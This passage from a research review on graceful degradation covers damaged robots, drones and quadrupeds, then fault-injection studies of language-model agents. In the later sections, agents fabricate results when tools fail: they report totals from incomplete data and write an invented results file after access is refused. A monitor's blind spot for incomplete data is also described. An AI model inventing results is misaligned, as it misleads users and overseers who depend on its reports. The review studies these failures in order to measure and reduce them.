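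The main weakness is that someone has to know how the parts depend on one another. Describing these dependencies by hand was too expensive in a study of a power grid, so the researchers used a tool that inferred them from network traffic. The results were promising, but the researchers in the military study considered such tools unreliable.

Wargames and red teams use people to play the attackers. In a wargame, the attack is simulated, and the defenders still have to assume the attacker's goals and abilities. A red team attacks the real system, which may reveal weaknesses that no model contains. But organisations limit what the team may do to a live system, and the result depends on the team's skill. Both exercises are expensive, so an organisation usually holds them only once. One attack can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't show how often the system would withstand such attacks.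 A simulation can estimate this by repeating the attack hundreds of times.

### Faults that no one included

Repeating a simulation does not show how a system handles a fault that the program leaves out. Ligo and colleagues point out that a simulation, however detailed, accounts only for known threats and dependencies. Some omissions are deliberate. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026), another study of drones that reconnect after an attack, explicitly assumes that all the damage happens at once, before the recovery begins, that radio links do not suffer lasting random outages, and that the drones know the last positions of those they have lost. The results therefore do not cover a second attack during the recovery.

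According to O'Keeffe, earlier research on fault tolerance in robot swarms concentrated on sudden failures in a few robots while the rest worked perfectly. Yet a 2003 reliability study of real mobile robots had already identified gradual wear of sensors and motors as one of the most common causes of failure. Wear affects every robot to some degree, so a detector that finds faulty robots by comparing them with healthy neighbours may have no healthy neighbours to use.

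## Experiments with damaged physical robots

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to measure its effect, such as removing a robot's leg. The main advantage of doing this on a real robot is that friction, loose joints and motor delays affect the result even if nobody has modelled them. But researchers still choose the faults, and most of these experiments are small.

### Searching a map of gaits

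*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers damaged a six-legged walking robot and a robotic arm, and software then searched for new ways to move them. Robots at that time usually recovered by diagnosing the damage and then using a prepared response. This fails if the diagnosis is wrong or if nobody has prepared the right response. Cully and colleagues left out the diagnosis and prepared thousands of different gaits, hoping that some would still work after any damage.

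They built this collection, which they call a behaviour-performance map, by simulating the intact robot:

1. The software generates random gaits, each defined by 36 settings for the movement of the joints, and simulates them to find their speeds.
2. It sorts the gaits into types by how much of the time each of the six legs touches the ground. With five steps per leg, from never to always, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types.
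3. It keeps only the fastest gait of each type.
4. It picks a stored gait at random, changes it slightly and simulates the result. If the new gait is the first or fastest of its type, the software stores it.
5. It repeats the fourth step, for 40 million simulated gaits in all.

Building the map took about two weeks on one computer, but it only has to be done once for each robot design. The map contained about 13,000 gaits. Many are slower than the intact robot's best gait, but a gait that hardly uses the middle left leg may be the best one available when that leg is missing.

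After the damage, the software treats the speeds in the map as guesses. It chooses a gait with a high predicted speed, a very uncertain one, or a compromise between the two. The robot tries the gait, and a depth camera estimates its actual speed. The software then corrects its predictions for all types of gait:

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

Here μ(x) is the new prediction for gait type x, and P(x) is its speed in the map. The list m contains the speeds measured so far, and p contains the map's speeds for the same gaits. The term k describes how similar the tested gaits are to x, and K describes how similar they are to one another. For example, if the map gives a speed of 0.30 metres per second, the robot reaches only 0.05, and measurement noise is negligible, the prediction for a gait with a similarity of 0.8 to the tested one falls by 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 metres per second. One failed trial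 can therefore rule out many similar gaits. The search ends when a tested gait reaches more than 90 per cent of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each of six conditions, five times with each of eight maps. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time. The last two columns of the table show how the choice of baseline changes the result.

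| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median after search (m/s) | 5th to 95th percentile | Share of 0.24 m/s | Share of 0.32 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 | 133% | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 | 100% | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 | 92% | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 | 88% | 66% |
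| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 | 71% | 53% |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 | 125% | 94% |

With the standard gait, a shortened leg and two missing legs each cut the robot's speed by around 80 per cent, so the robot did not degrade gracefully. After the search, its speed fell gradually with the severity of the damage.

The robot with a shortened leg seems to recover completely if the baseline is the standard gait. But the search also found a faster gait for the undamaged robot, so part of the improvement comes from replacing a mediocre gait. Recovery is only 75 per cent complete if the baseline is the undamaged robot's best gait.

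In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The middle 90 per cent of searches took between 24 and 134 seconds. Even if a robot with a missing leg makes no progress during a 66-second search, it loses only the 2.6 metres it could have limped in that time. The faster gait it finds makes up this distance in about 16 seconds.

The software compares each gait with its own predictions, which fall as trials fail, so these times do not measure the return to a fixed level of performance. When a robot is missing two legs, the search can end with a gait of 0.17 metres per second, and it counts as finished just as a search that ends at 0.24 does. The arm experiment had a clearer target. An arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin, and recovery meant getting within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre. Cully and colleagues tested 14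 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, with 15 maps for each. The arm usually recovered in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

### Calculating a new gait before moving

A failed trial can damage a robot further. In *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, Farghdani and Chhabra (2025) therefore completed the search for a new gait in a simulation of the damaged robot before making the real one walk. Their method first chooses an order of steps that always keeps at least three feet on the ground. It then improves 30 candidate gaits over 60 rounds, rewarding forward distance and penalising sideways drift, turning and rocking.

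The experiments tested the method on a small six-legged robot with one or two legs removed. The table shows how far the robot moved in ten seconds, averaged over ten solutions for each fault. It gives the size of the drift and turn, but not their direction.

| Missing legs | Forward before (cm) | Forward after (cm) | Sideways after (cm) | Turn after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One front leg | Fell | 69.5 | 4.1 | 4.3° |
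| One middle leg | 26.6 | 66.9 | 9.4 | 13.0° |
| Both middle legs | 1.5 | 52.7 | 10.1 | 5.8° |
| A front leg and the opposite rear leg | Fell | 28.1 | 9.3 | 19.5° |

The loss depends partly on which legs are missing. With four legs left, the robot walked almost twice as far when the two middle legs were missing as when two legs at opposite corners were missing. Farghdani and Chhabra do not report how far the intact robot walks in ten seconds, so we can't calculate from these distances what share of function was kept or restored.

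They describe the sideways drift as minimal, but in the last case it is a third of the forward distance. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), a simulation study of a six-legged robot, uses a score that would show such problems:

q = (s × p × e × u)^(1/4)

The four factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1, compare the robot's speed, straightness, energy use and stability with those of an intact robot on equally slippery ground. Because the score multiplies them, a robot can't make up for a poor result on one with a good result on another. A robot that scores 0.1 for straightness and 1 for the other three gets 0.56 overall, while an ordinary average would give 0.78. If the robot is stable less than 95 per cent of the time, its score is zero.

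The real robot walked slightly less far than the simulation predicted and turned more. Farghdani and Chhabra attribute the differences to simplified friction, overloaded joint controllers, play in the legs and an off-centre weight. The calculation took less than an hour. Cully and colleagues' method needed only a minute after the damage, but it also required two weeks of computing beforehand. Farghdani and Chhabra's method assumes that the software already has information about which leg is missing, so the hour doesn't include time for finding out. Their method also requires at least two working legs on each side.

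### Drones that give up their heading

A walking robot can stand still while software looks for a new gait, but a drone that loses a rotor falls immediately. A quadrotor drone has four rotors, two turning clockwise and two anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel out. If one rotor stops, the opposite one has to almost stop too, to keep the drone from tipping over. The two that still carry the weight turn the same way, so the body spins in the other direction, speeding up until air resistance prevents it from going any faster.

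After one rotor fails, the drone's remaining rotors can't control height, position and heading all at once. Engineers therefore design the controller to give up heading, which lets the drone spin, and to keep control of tilt, and with it height and position. This is graceful degradation by design, because the engineers decide in advance which function the drone loses first. A spinning drone can still deliver parcels, but it can't do a job that requires filming with a fixed camera. A test with one failed rotor doesn't show whether the loss would stay gradual if a second one failed.

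Controllers of this kind date back to at least 2014, but many studies gave the controller information about the fault and used satellite positioning or external cameras to locate the drone. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that needs neither fault information nor external positioning. It weighs 1.15 kilograms and has a laser scanner that covers all horizontal directions and four plates on its landing gear that slow the drone's spin. When a motor runs at a fifth of the commanded speed or less, the software reports a motor failure, limits the drone's acceleration and plans gentler paths.

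In one test, an experimenter jammed a motor by hitting a propeller with a wooden stick while the drone hovered at 1 metre. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The drone fell to 0.45 metres, then climbed back to 1 metre while spinning almost twice a second. A drone hovering below about half a metre would probably have hit the ground.

Zhou and colleagues also flew the drone along a figure-eight at up to 1 metre per second. In two flights with a stopped motor, the typical distance from the planned path was 0.15 metres and the largest was 0.34. With a propeller removed, the typical error was 0.06 metres while hovering and 0.14 on the figure-eight. The drone also flew through a forest at 0.8 metres per second and passed through a gap less than a metre wide, with a typical error of 0.09 metres. Zhou and colleagues do not report the same flights with four working rotors, so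 the precision lost to the fault is unknown.

In both the simulation and the hardware tests, the drone spun at 11 radians per second and the software detected a stopped motor in about 30 milliseconds. The simulated drone took nearly three seconds to steady its tilt, but Zhou and colleagues give no recovery time for the real drone. They leave the loss of two rotors and flight in strong wind to future work.

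Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026), in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, prove that, under certain assumptions, their controller keeps a drone with a failed rotor on its path if the drone starts there with a suitable orientation. This is a mathematical result, like the worst-case calculations for lost actuators described earlier, and they have tested the controller only in simulation.

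### Four-legged robots at work

Recent controllers for four-legged robots can also change the robot's gait as soon as a motor fails, without pausing to search, because engineers train them in simulation on thousands of random faults. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed hardware results, from tests on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, fitted with an arm. In each trial, the robot had to pick up an object from the ground and place it on a table despite a fault in one leg joint. The table shows how many of 20 trials succeeded and, in brackets, how many times the robot stayed upright.

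| Height of the table | Weakened motor | Motor without power | Locked joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 19 (20) | 18 (20) | 16 (19) |
| 75 cm | 18 (20) | 16 (19) | 14 (17) |
| 90 cm | 16 (19) | 13 (16) | 9 (14) |

The robot stayed upright in 164 of the 180 trials but completed the task in only 139. It has to tilt its body steeply to reach the highest table, but the software limits the tilt to prevent a fall. Robustness in the hardest case would be 70 per cent if measured by falls avoided and 45 per cent if measured by objects delivered.

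Success declines gradually from left to right in each row. However, the three faults don't form a single scale of severity, and the joint may matter as well. Zhong and colleagues' example trials involve a weakened hip, an unpowered thigh and a locked calf, and in their simulations calf faults were the hardest and hip faults the easiest. With only 20 trials per cell, the difference between 13 and 9 successes could be due to chance. No trials used a healthy robot, so the failures at 90 centimetres may not all be due to the faults.

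In the simulations, the robot stayed upright in 81 per cent of runs with an unpowered motor, averaged over six joints. The real robot stayed upright in 55 of 60 trials, or 92 per cent. The simulated robot had a different task, which was to walk at a set speed and then follow a moving target with its arm, so the higher figure for the real robot doesn't show that the simulation underestimated how often it would stay upright.

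Two other studies from 2026 tested more severe faults or a heavier machine, but they report no measurements from their hardware tests. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) had a Go2 cross rocks on three legs and flat ground using only its front legs. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) cut the power to one knee of a 68-kilogram robot, which kept walking on a flat floor. In simulation, a similar robot climbed stairs and ramps with a fault, but its controller received exact terrain heights from the simulator. The real robot had no system for measuring the terrain, so the hardware test doesn't confirm the stair and ramp results.

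### Detecting a fault or training for it

Alexis (2020) argues in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy* that a robot has to detect a fault and estimate its condition before it can respond with a suitable policy. The search by Cully and colleagues is a counterexample, since it only needs to detect a drop in performance. But the search takes time and requires physical trials. For a faster response, engineers can build a separate fault detector or train one controller to cope with many faults.

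Zhong and colleagues used a detector that identified a faulty joint in about 0.05 seconds. They compared four versions of their controller in simulation. With an unpowered motor, the version without any fault tolerance kept the robot upright in 29 per cent of runs. This rose to 53 per cent for the version with posture limits but no detector for the legs, 70 per cent for the version with the detector but no posture limits, and 81 per cent for the complete system. Information about the fault therefore helped even though the controllers had encountered faults in training.

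Turrisi and colleagues used the detector to switch between specialists, each trained for one kind of fault. In simulation, the specialists did about as well as a single general controller when nothing was broken and much better when both hind legs had failed. Even specialists with small neural networks matched a general controller with a large one. This comparison doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributes by itself. It also can't show how gracefully either controller degrades, because performance was measured by the training reward, whose formula changes with the number of failed legs. For example, the robot gets no reward for holding its body at the right height once two legs have failed.

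The main drawback of specialists is that someone has to list the faults in advance. Turrisi and colleagues trained four specialists on more than 16,000 simulated robots, about 4,000 for each condition, and they expect training to become less efficient as the list grows.

Gravina and colleagues trained their controller without a separate fault detector, rewarding it for reconstructing hidden information, including which joint had failed, from recent sensor readings. Adding one earlier reading, a fiftieth of a second old, produced most of the improvement. Of the versions they compared, this version came closest to a controller that received the fault information directly. Choosing between detection and trained tolerance therefore partly means choosing whether engineers get a separate diagnosis they can check.

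A rotor-failure detector also has to be fast. Zhou and colleagues compared theirs with a slower one in simulation. Both saved every hovering drone, but at 2 metres per second the faster detector saved 90 to 100 per cent of flights and the slower one 60 to 70 per cent. When a rotor failed during take-off, only the drone with the faster detector, which needed 0.02 seconds, avoided a crash. A drone with a controller designed to tolerate rotor loss without any detection also crashed.

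Faults outside the training set are a problem for both approaches but don't always cause failure. Zhong and colleagues trained their system only on weakened motors, yet the real robot stayed upright in 50 of 60 trials with a locked joint. None of these studies compared the two approaches on the same physical robot, so the evidence that detection helps comes from simulation.

### What the hardware tests measured

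| Study | Performance measure | Baseline | Runs on hardware | Loss and recovery | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cully and colleagues, walking robot | Walking speed | Standard gait, 0.24 m/s | 40 per condition | From 13–21% of the baseline to 71–100% | Median 66 seconds |
| Farghdani and Chhabra | Distance in ten seconds | None | Averages over ten solutions per fault | From at most 27 cm to 28–70 cm | Under an hour of computing |
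| Zhou and colleagues | Height and distance from the path | Hovering height, 1 m | One or two flights of each kind | From 0.45 m back to 1 m | Not reported |
| Zhong and colleagues | Objects placed, robot upright | None | 20 per condition | 45–95% success during the fault | Not reported |
| Turrisi and colleagues | None reported | None | Demonstration | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gravina and colleagues | None reported | None | Demonstration | Not reported | Not reported |

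A 2015 experiment showed a damaged robot walking again after about a minute. Newer experiments have shown a drone that recovers in the air and finds its way through a forest, and a four-legged robot that finishes a task with a failed motor. Measurement has not improved in the same way, since only the oldest study in the table reports a baseline, a loss and a recovery time for the same machine, and even that study doesn't publish a full performance curve.

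Each study used only one or two types of machine, and the researchers chose faults that they expected the robot to survive or had included in its training. No study disabled a sensor. Apart from the forest flight and the walk across rocks, most tests took place indoors or on level ground. Alexis called for field tests and independent replication in 2020. The failures in public use, covered later, include conditions that researchers had not chosen to test.

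The runs were also short. Farghdani and Chhabra report distances walked in ten seconds, and the indoor flight by Zhou and colleagues lasted 67 seconds. A robot that compensates for a dead motor puts more load on the others, and Zhong and colleagues warn that sustained loads can overheat a motor. A robot that walks well on three legs for ten seconds could therefore lose a second motor a few minutes later.

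## Fault tests of agents that run on language models

An agent that runs on a language model may show no outward sign of a fault, unlike a walking robot that limps when it loses a motor. This is because many faults reach the agent as incorrect text, which can look just like correct text.

Such an agent works in a loop. A language model receives a goal in ordinary words and a list of tools. For an office assistant, the tools are programs such as a calendar or a database, and for a robot they are skills such as "go to the kitchen" or "pick up the cup". The model plans a step and writes a request for a tool. Conventional software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before planning the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a request. ReAct, a well-known version, alternates reasoning with tool calls. In Reflexion, another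 version, the model comments on its failures before it tries again.

A tester can interfere with this loop by rewording the goal, moving an object in a simulated house, or placing a small program between the agent and its tools. This program delays a tool's result or replaces it with an error message or wrong data. The tester doesn't need to change the agent or the tools, and so can run the same task with and without the fault.

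### Ten household agents in a simulator

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) compares ten methods of controlling a household robot with a language model. The robots attempted 400 simulated tasks, such as finding objects and carrying them to another room, while the testers disturbed the house, the objects or the wording of the instructions. The study turns three of Woods's four concepts into measures of recovery cost, stability and stress capacity.

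Recovery cost is the extra effort a robot needs to get back on course:

C = (1 / W) × Σ (Δτ / τ\*) × g

The sum covers every step from when the robot leaves its normal course until its performance is acceptable again. Δτ is the time a step takes, τ\* is the normal time for a comparable step, and W is the work that remained when the trouble began. The intensity g combines extra planning, extra movement, and a backlog of unfinished work and risk, all relative to a normal run. An excess counts for more if undisturbed runs rarely vary by that much, and a step that needs less effort than usual counts as zero. For example, if ten units of work remain and the robot spends five steps recovering, each taking twice the normal time with an intensity of 3, the result is 5 × 2 × 3 / 10 = 3.

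Stability, β, measures how much a small change in the task alters the course of a run:

β = largest value of |ℓ(changed run) − ℓ(original run)| / size of the change

Here ℓ measures how erratic a run is. At each step a program estimates the reward the robot can still expect, and ℓ rises when this estimate fluctuates. If a rewording of size 0.5 raises ℓ from 0.20 to 0.35, the ratio is 0.3. A lower β is better, but a robot that fails the same way every time also has a β near zero. Since β is the largest ratio found, further tests can raise it but not lower it, so a comparison is fair only if every method faces the same tests.

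Stress capacity is the highest level of stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the robot still meets its requirements. At each level λ, the study compares progress, completed parts of the task, recovery cost, stability and safety violations with set limits. This gives five ratios, and a ratio of at least 1 means that the robot is within the limit. Then

M(λ) = average of the K lowest ratios − 1

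λ\* = highest λ at which M(λ) is at least 0

Averaging lets a high ratio on one requirement make up for a low ratio on another. If K is 2 and the two lowest ratios are 0.8 and 1.3, the margin is 0.05, and the robot passes despite missing one limit by a fifth. Failures at lower levels also do not reduce the capacity, so a robot that passes at 0.2, fails at 0.4 and passes at 0.6 has a capacity of 0.6. The capacity does not measure graceful degradation either. A method that declines gradually up to 0.85 has the same capacity as one that works perfectly up to 0.85 and then collapses.

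| Method | Success | Recovery cost | β | Stress capacity | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 57.0% | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 | 4,682 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 4,390 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 4,846 |
| SMART-LLM | 55.7% | 28.2 | 0.339 | 0.40 | 5,085 |
| Baseline | 53.0% | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 | 3,671 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 3,670 |
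| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 3,084 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 3,374 |
| CLARE | 28.4% | 21.6 | 0.344 | 0.72 | 4,249 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2% | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 | 4,688 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times as high, a difference that success rate alone would not show. However, CoPAL's runs take more steps than Reflexion's despite its lower recovery cost. The choice of normal run may explain part of this. The study takes its normal values from "clean or reference" runs, and if it compares each method with its own clean runs, a method that is always slow is held to an easier standard.

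No method is best on every measure. CoPAL has the highest stress capacity. InnerMono has the best stability but needs a lot of resources to recover, while AgentEvolver needs fairly few but has the lowest stress capacity. The unnamed baseline does surprisingly well. Only InnerMono has a better β, only CoPAL has a higher stress capacity, and the best success rate is four percentage points above the baseline's.

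ReAct has the lowest recovery cost but succeeds in only 38.5 per cent of runs. Recovery cost, like recovery time, has no natural value for a run that never recovers. If the calculation leaves out such runs, or stops when the robot gives up, a method that abandons difficult tasks will have a misleadingly low recovery cost. This could explain ReAct's result, but the figures do not prove it.

The study also modified the control software to improve each property in turn. To reduce the effort of recovery, the software suggested remedies such as looking for a lost object again. To improve stability, it kept a record of finished and unfinished subtasks. To improve tolerance of stress, it detected when the robot was waiting or repeating itself and prompted the planner to act or stop.

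| Aim of the change | Recovery cost | β | Completion in stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper recovery | 59.1 → 33.7 | 0.683 → 0.687 | 0.887 → 0.819 |
| Greater stability | 51.0 → 43.0 | 0.679 → 0.677 | 0.903 → 0.750 |
| Greater tolerance of stress | 36.7 → 99.6 | 0.692 → 0.637 | 0.833 → 0.917 |

Improving stress tolerance nearly tripled the recovery cost, which supports the study's claim of a trade-off. But the change meant to improve stability barely altered β and reduced completion by a sixth, while the change aimed at stress lowered β by 8 per cent. The study doesn't give stress capacity before and after the stress change, and reports only that the formal stress test went from incomplete to complete. These figures also don't match the main comparison, where the baseline's recovery cost was 25.0 and the worst β was 0.400. The conditions must have differed, so only the change within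 each row is informative.

The scores depend partly on a language model, which rates each run for progress, sensible actions and efficiency. These ratings affect ℓ, and through it β and stress capacity. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found that two such judges chose the same category for only 67 per cent of 216 runs when sorting them by the agent's behaviour, but agreed on 94 per cent when comparing final answers with a known correct answer. The household ratings are closer to the behaviour judgements, which were less reliable. The household paper also leaves the exact disturbances, the settings of the ten methods and much of the calculation to its code repository, and it has no results from physical robots.

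### Model size and fault tolerance

The household study disturbed a simulated world, whereas most other tests of language-model agents make the agents' tools fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines three difficulties in one measure, R(k, ε, λ), which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task when the tester has reworded the instructions to degree ε and the tools fail at intensity λ. Repeated success is a demanding standard because an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of independent runs succeeds twice in a row 81 per cent of the time, and ten times in a row only 35 per cent of the time.

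Gupta ran 1,280 trials of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling support tickets, with at most two runs per condition. Rewording reduced Gemini's success from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent. When roughly one tool call in six failed, ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that reflection may make faults worse, but with so few faults the difference could be due to chance. Gupta's claim that a single-run success rate overstates reliability by 20 to 40 per cent goes beyond the results. The largest gap in the breakdown by type of task is between 87.5 per cent for one run and 75 per cent for two, an overstatement of about 17 per cent.

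*Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that this benchmark covers only two models and short tasks. The benchmark also can't show whether larger models cope better. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues tested this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), using two open models from the same family with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. To choose realistic faults, they sorted 57,240 online discussions about tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. They then injected errors, delays, wrong data and missing replies in the proportions they had found. About 91 per cent of the faults in this mix were permanent, partly because people are more likely to report a fault that persists.

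The experiment combined the two models with three agent frameworks (the software that runs the loop) and 25 tasks. Each combination ran three times in each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without the fault-injecting program, with the program idle, and with it active. The idle program had no clear effect on the scores, so those runs provide a sound baseline. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 10. The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23, which means the agents kept 40 per cent of their performance.

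The larger model did not keep a larger share than the smaller one, with an estimated difference of −0.009 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). In the paper's subtitle, scale "does not purchase fault tolerance", but the interval is too wide to support such a firm conclusion. The average share was about 0.40, so the larger model might keep nearly twice as much as the smaller one, or almost nothing. It also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1 per cent against 95.6), but half of that gap was present without faults, and chance could explain the rest.

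The number of faults in a run hardly affected its score. The first fault was usually permanent and spoiled every later tool call, so a longer run had more faults but was no harder for the agent. The experiment therefore shows how much performance the agents lost, but not whether they degrade gracefully.

In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave correct answers in 33.0 per cent of faulted runs, against 18.9 per cent for one with 8 billion. The larger model may tolerate faults better, or it may simply be better at the tasks. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tests without faults, but they don't report how often each model succeeded, so their published results don't show which explanation is right.

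### Retries and invented results

Kaynar and colleagues gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault across 2,100 runs. Each task had a known answer and another way to reach it if the usual tool failed. They graded each answer as correct, as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values, or as an honest failure if it reported the problem or gave no result.

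| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

A more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, graded the answers but did not take the test, so these rates may not apply to the strongest models.

The most dangerous fault was an incomplete result that looked complete. Agents fabricated in 38 per cent of runs with this fault. When they were refused permission, they fabricated in 15 per cent of runs and failed honestly in 78 per cent. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

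Kaynar and colleagues varied only the content of the tool's reply, to check that it was responsible for the fabrication. The agents fabricated in 35 per cent of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, and in 16 per cent when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. The researchers conclude that the type of fault determines the kind of failure more than the model does. Fault type does explain more of the variation in fabrication than the model, but neither explains much (6 and 4 per cent respectively).

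When faults were lasting, agents fabricated results less often after many retries than after few. Those that had retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 21 per cent of runs, and those that had retried at least three times did so in 7 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean that retrying makes an agent more honest. An incomplete result raises no error, so runs with incomplete results automatically fall into the low-retry group.

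Long series of pointless retries were uncommon. Agents retried a lasting fault three or more times in 129 of 1,535 runs, or 8 per cent. Iannillo and colleagues found three or more consecutive calls to the same failing tool in 38 of 450 runs, also 8 per cent, and the longest series had 12 retries. After a fault, their agents called a different tool 57 per cent of the time, stopped using tools 22 per cent of the time, and retried the same tool 21 per cent of the time. Of the three frameworks, the one that planned afresh after every round switched tools after 68 per cent of faults, while the other two were more likely to stop using tools and answer.

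Kaynar and colleagues instructed the agents never to invent values, but this helped only with visible faults. The overall fabrication rate fell from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent. For incomplete data, the rate rose from 38 to 40 per cent, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected. Preventing the models from reasoning before they acted raised the overall rate to 25.6 per cent.

The paper also tested a monitor, a second, stronger model assisted by a program that checks the agent's figures against the tools' output. The monitor raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and reduced fabrication to 10.8 per cent. For incomplete data, fabrication fell only to 32 per cent, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the tool returned and the check finds no error.

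### The delivery of an error message

An agent's response to a visible fault also depends on where the error appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The correct response was to repeat the call after a temporary error, change it after an error in the request, and stop and tell the user if access was refused.

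When an error arrived as the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37 per cent of cases. When software removed the failed call from the conversation and described it in a note in the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly to temporary errors and faulty requests. By contrast, Iannillo and colleagues claim, from reading models' written reasoning, that agents treat all failures as temporary. Those agents often changed the request instead of repeating it exactly.

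Removing the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop correctly after a permanent error. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95 per cent of cases with the ordinary message, but in only 2 per cent when the software replaced the failed call with a note. When the failed call stayed in the conversation and the note followed in a new user message, the model stopped every time. For the other models, keeping the failed call made almost no difference on average. The notes in this comparison also stated what to do next, so the results partly reflect how well models follow advice rather than how well they diagnose a fault.

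Woo and colleagues then built software that recognises errors and adds such notes automatically. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, it raised the pass rate on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. The software was limited partly by how well it recognised errors. Its rules, written before the test, gave the right advice for only 30 per cent of ToolMaze's visible errors, wrong advice for 4 per cent and no advice for the rest. Telling agents the exact type of fault raised the pass rate by another 17 to 19 points.

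In a small test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. Without the notes, the agent still wrote a file of results, which it must have invented, in two of six runs with a smaller model and three of six with a larger one. With the notes, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs and wrote no such file. Advice to retry is also risky because a repeated payment request may pay twice. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting that advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

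### Matching the repair to the fault

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (June 2026) let the software around the language model choose the repair. The software classifies the fault, picks a response such as retrying, correcting the request or fetching newer data, and then checks the result. A fixed budget limits the number of attempts.

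The paper compares this system with simpler ones in 9,000 runs on 100 tasks with simulated tools. It defines recovery rate as the share of detected failures that a system repairs, but the printed figures, such as 27.6 per cent for the self-repairing system, appear to be shares of all runs. The last column of the table corrects for this, assuming that every failed run contained a fault.

| System | Tasks completed | Completed under heavy faults | Share of faulted runs repaired |
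|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of steps | 70.1% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Retry only | 94.5% | 86.7% | 81% |
| Start again with a new plan | 93.8% | 85.2% | 77% |
| Self-repair | 98.8% | 97.3% | 96% |

With one attempt allowed, the self-repairing system completed 94.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 88.2 per cent for replanning and 85.3 per cent for retrying, so its advantage did not come simply from making more attempts. With five attempts, all three systems completed at least 99 per cent. Targeted repair is therefore most useful when attempts are expensive or slow.

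A separate test replaced correct results with wrong but plausible ones. Systems without a final check returned wrong answers in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, while the self-repairing system with its check returned no wrong answers. The test's design probably contributed to this result, because Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the check. Design probably also helped in the main comparison, where the software's list included a suitable repair for each of the seven types of fault. By contrast, the rules that Woo and colleagues wrote without seeing the benchmark's errors matched fewer than a third of them.

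The 9,000 runs did not use a language model. When Babu and Agrawal added one and tested it on 15 tasks, retrying, replanning and self-repair all succeeded every time. In another small test, switching on the final check raised the success rate from 96.7 to 100 per cent, a difference of one run in 30. The evidence for self-repair therefore comes almost entirely from simulated agents.

### Recovery time for software agents

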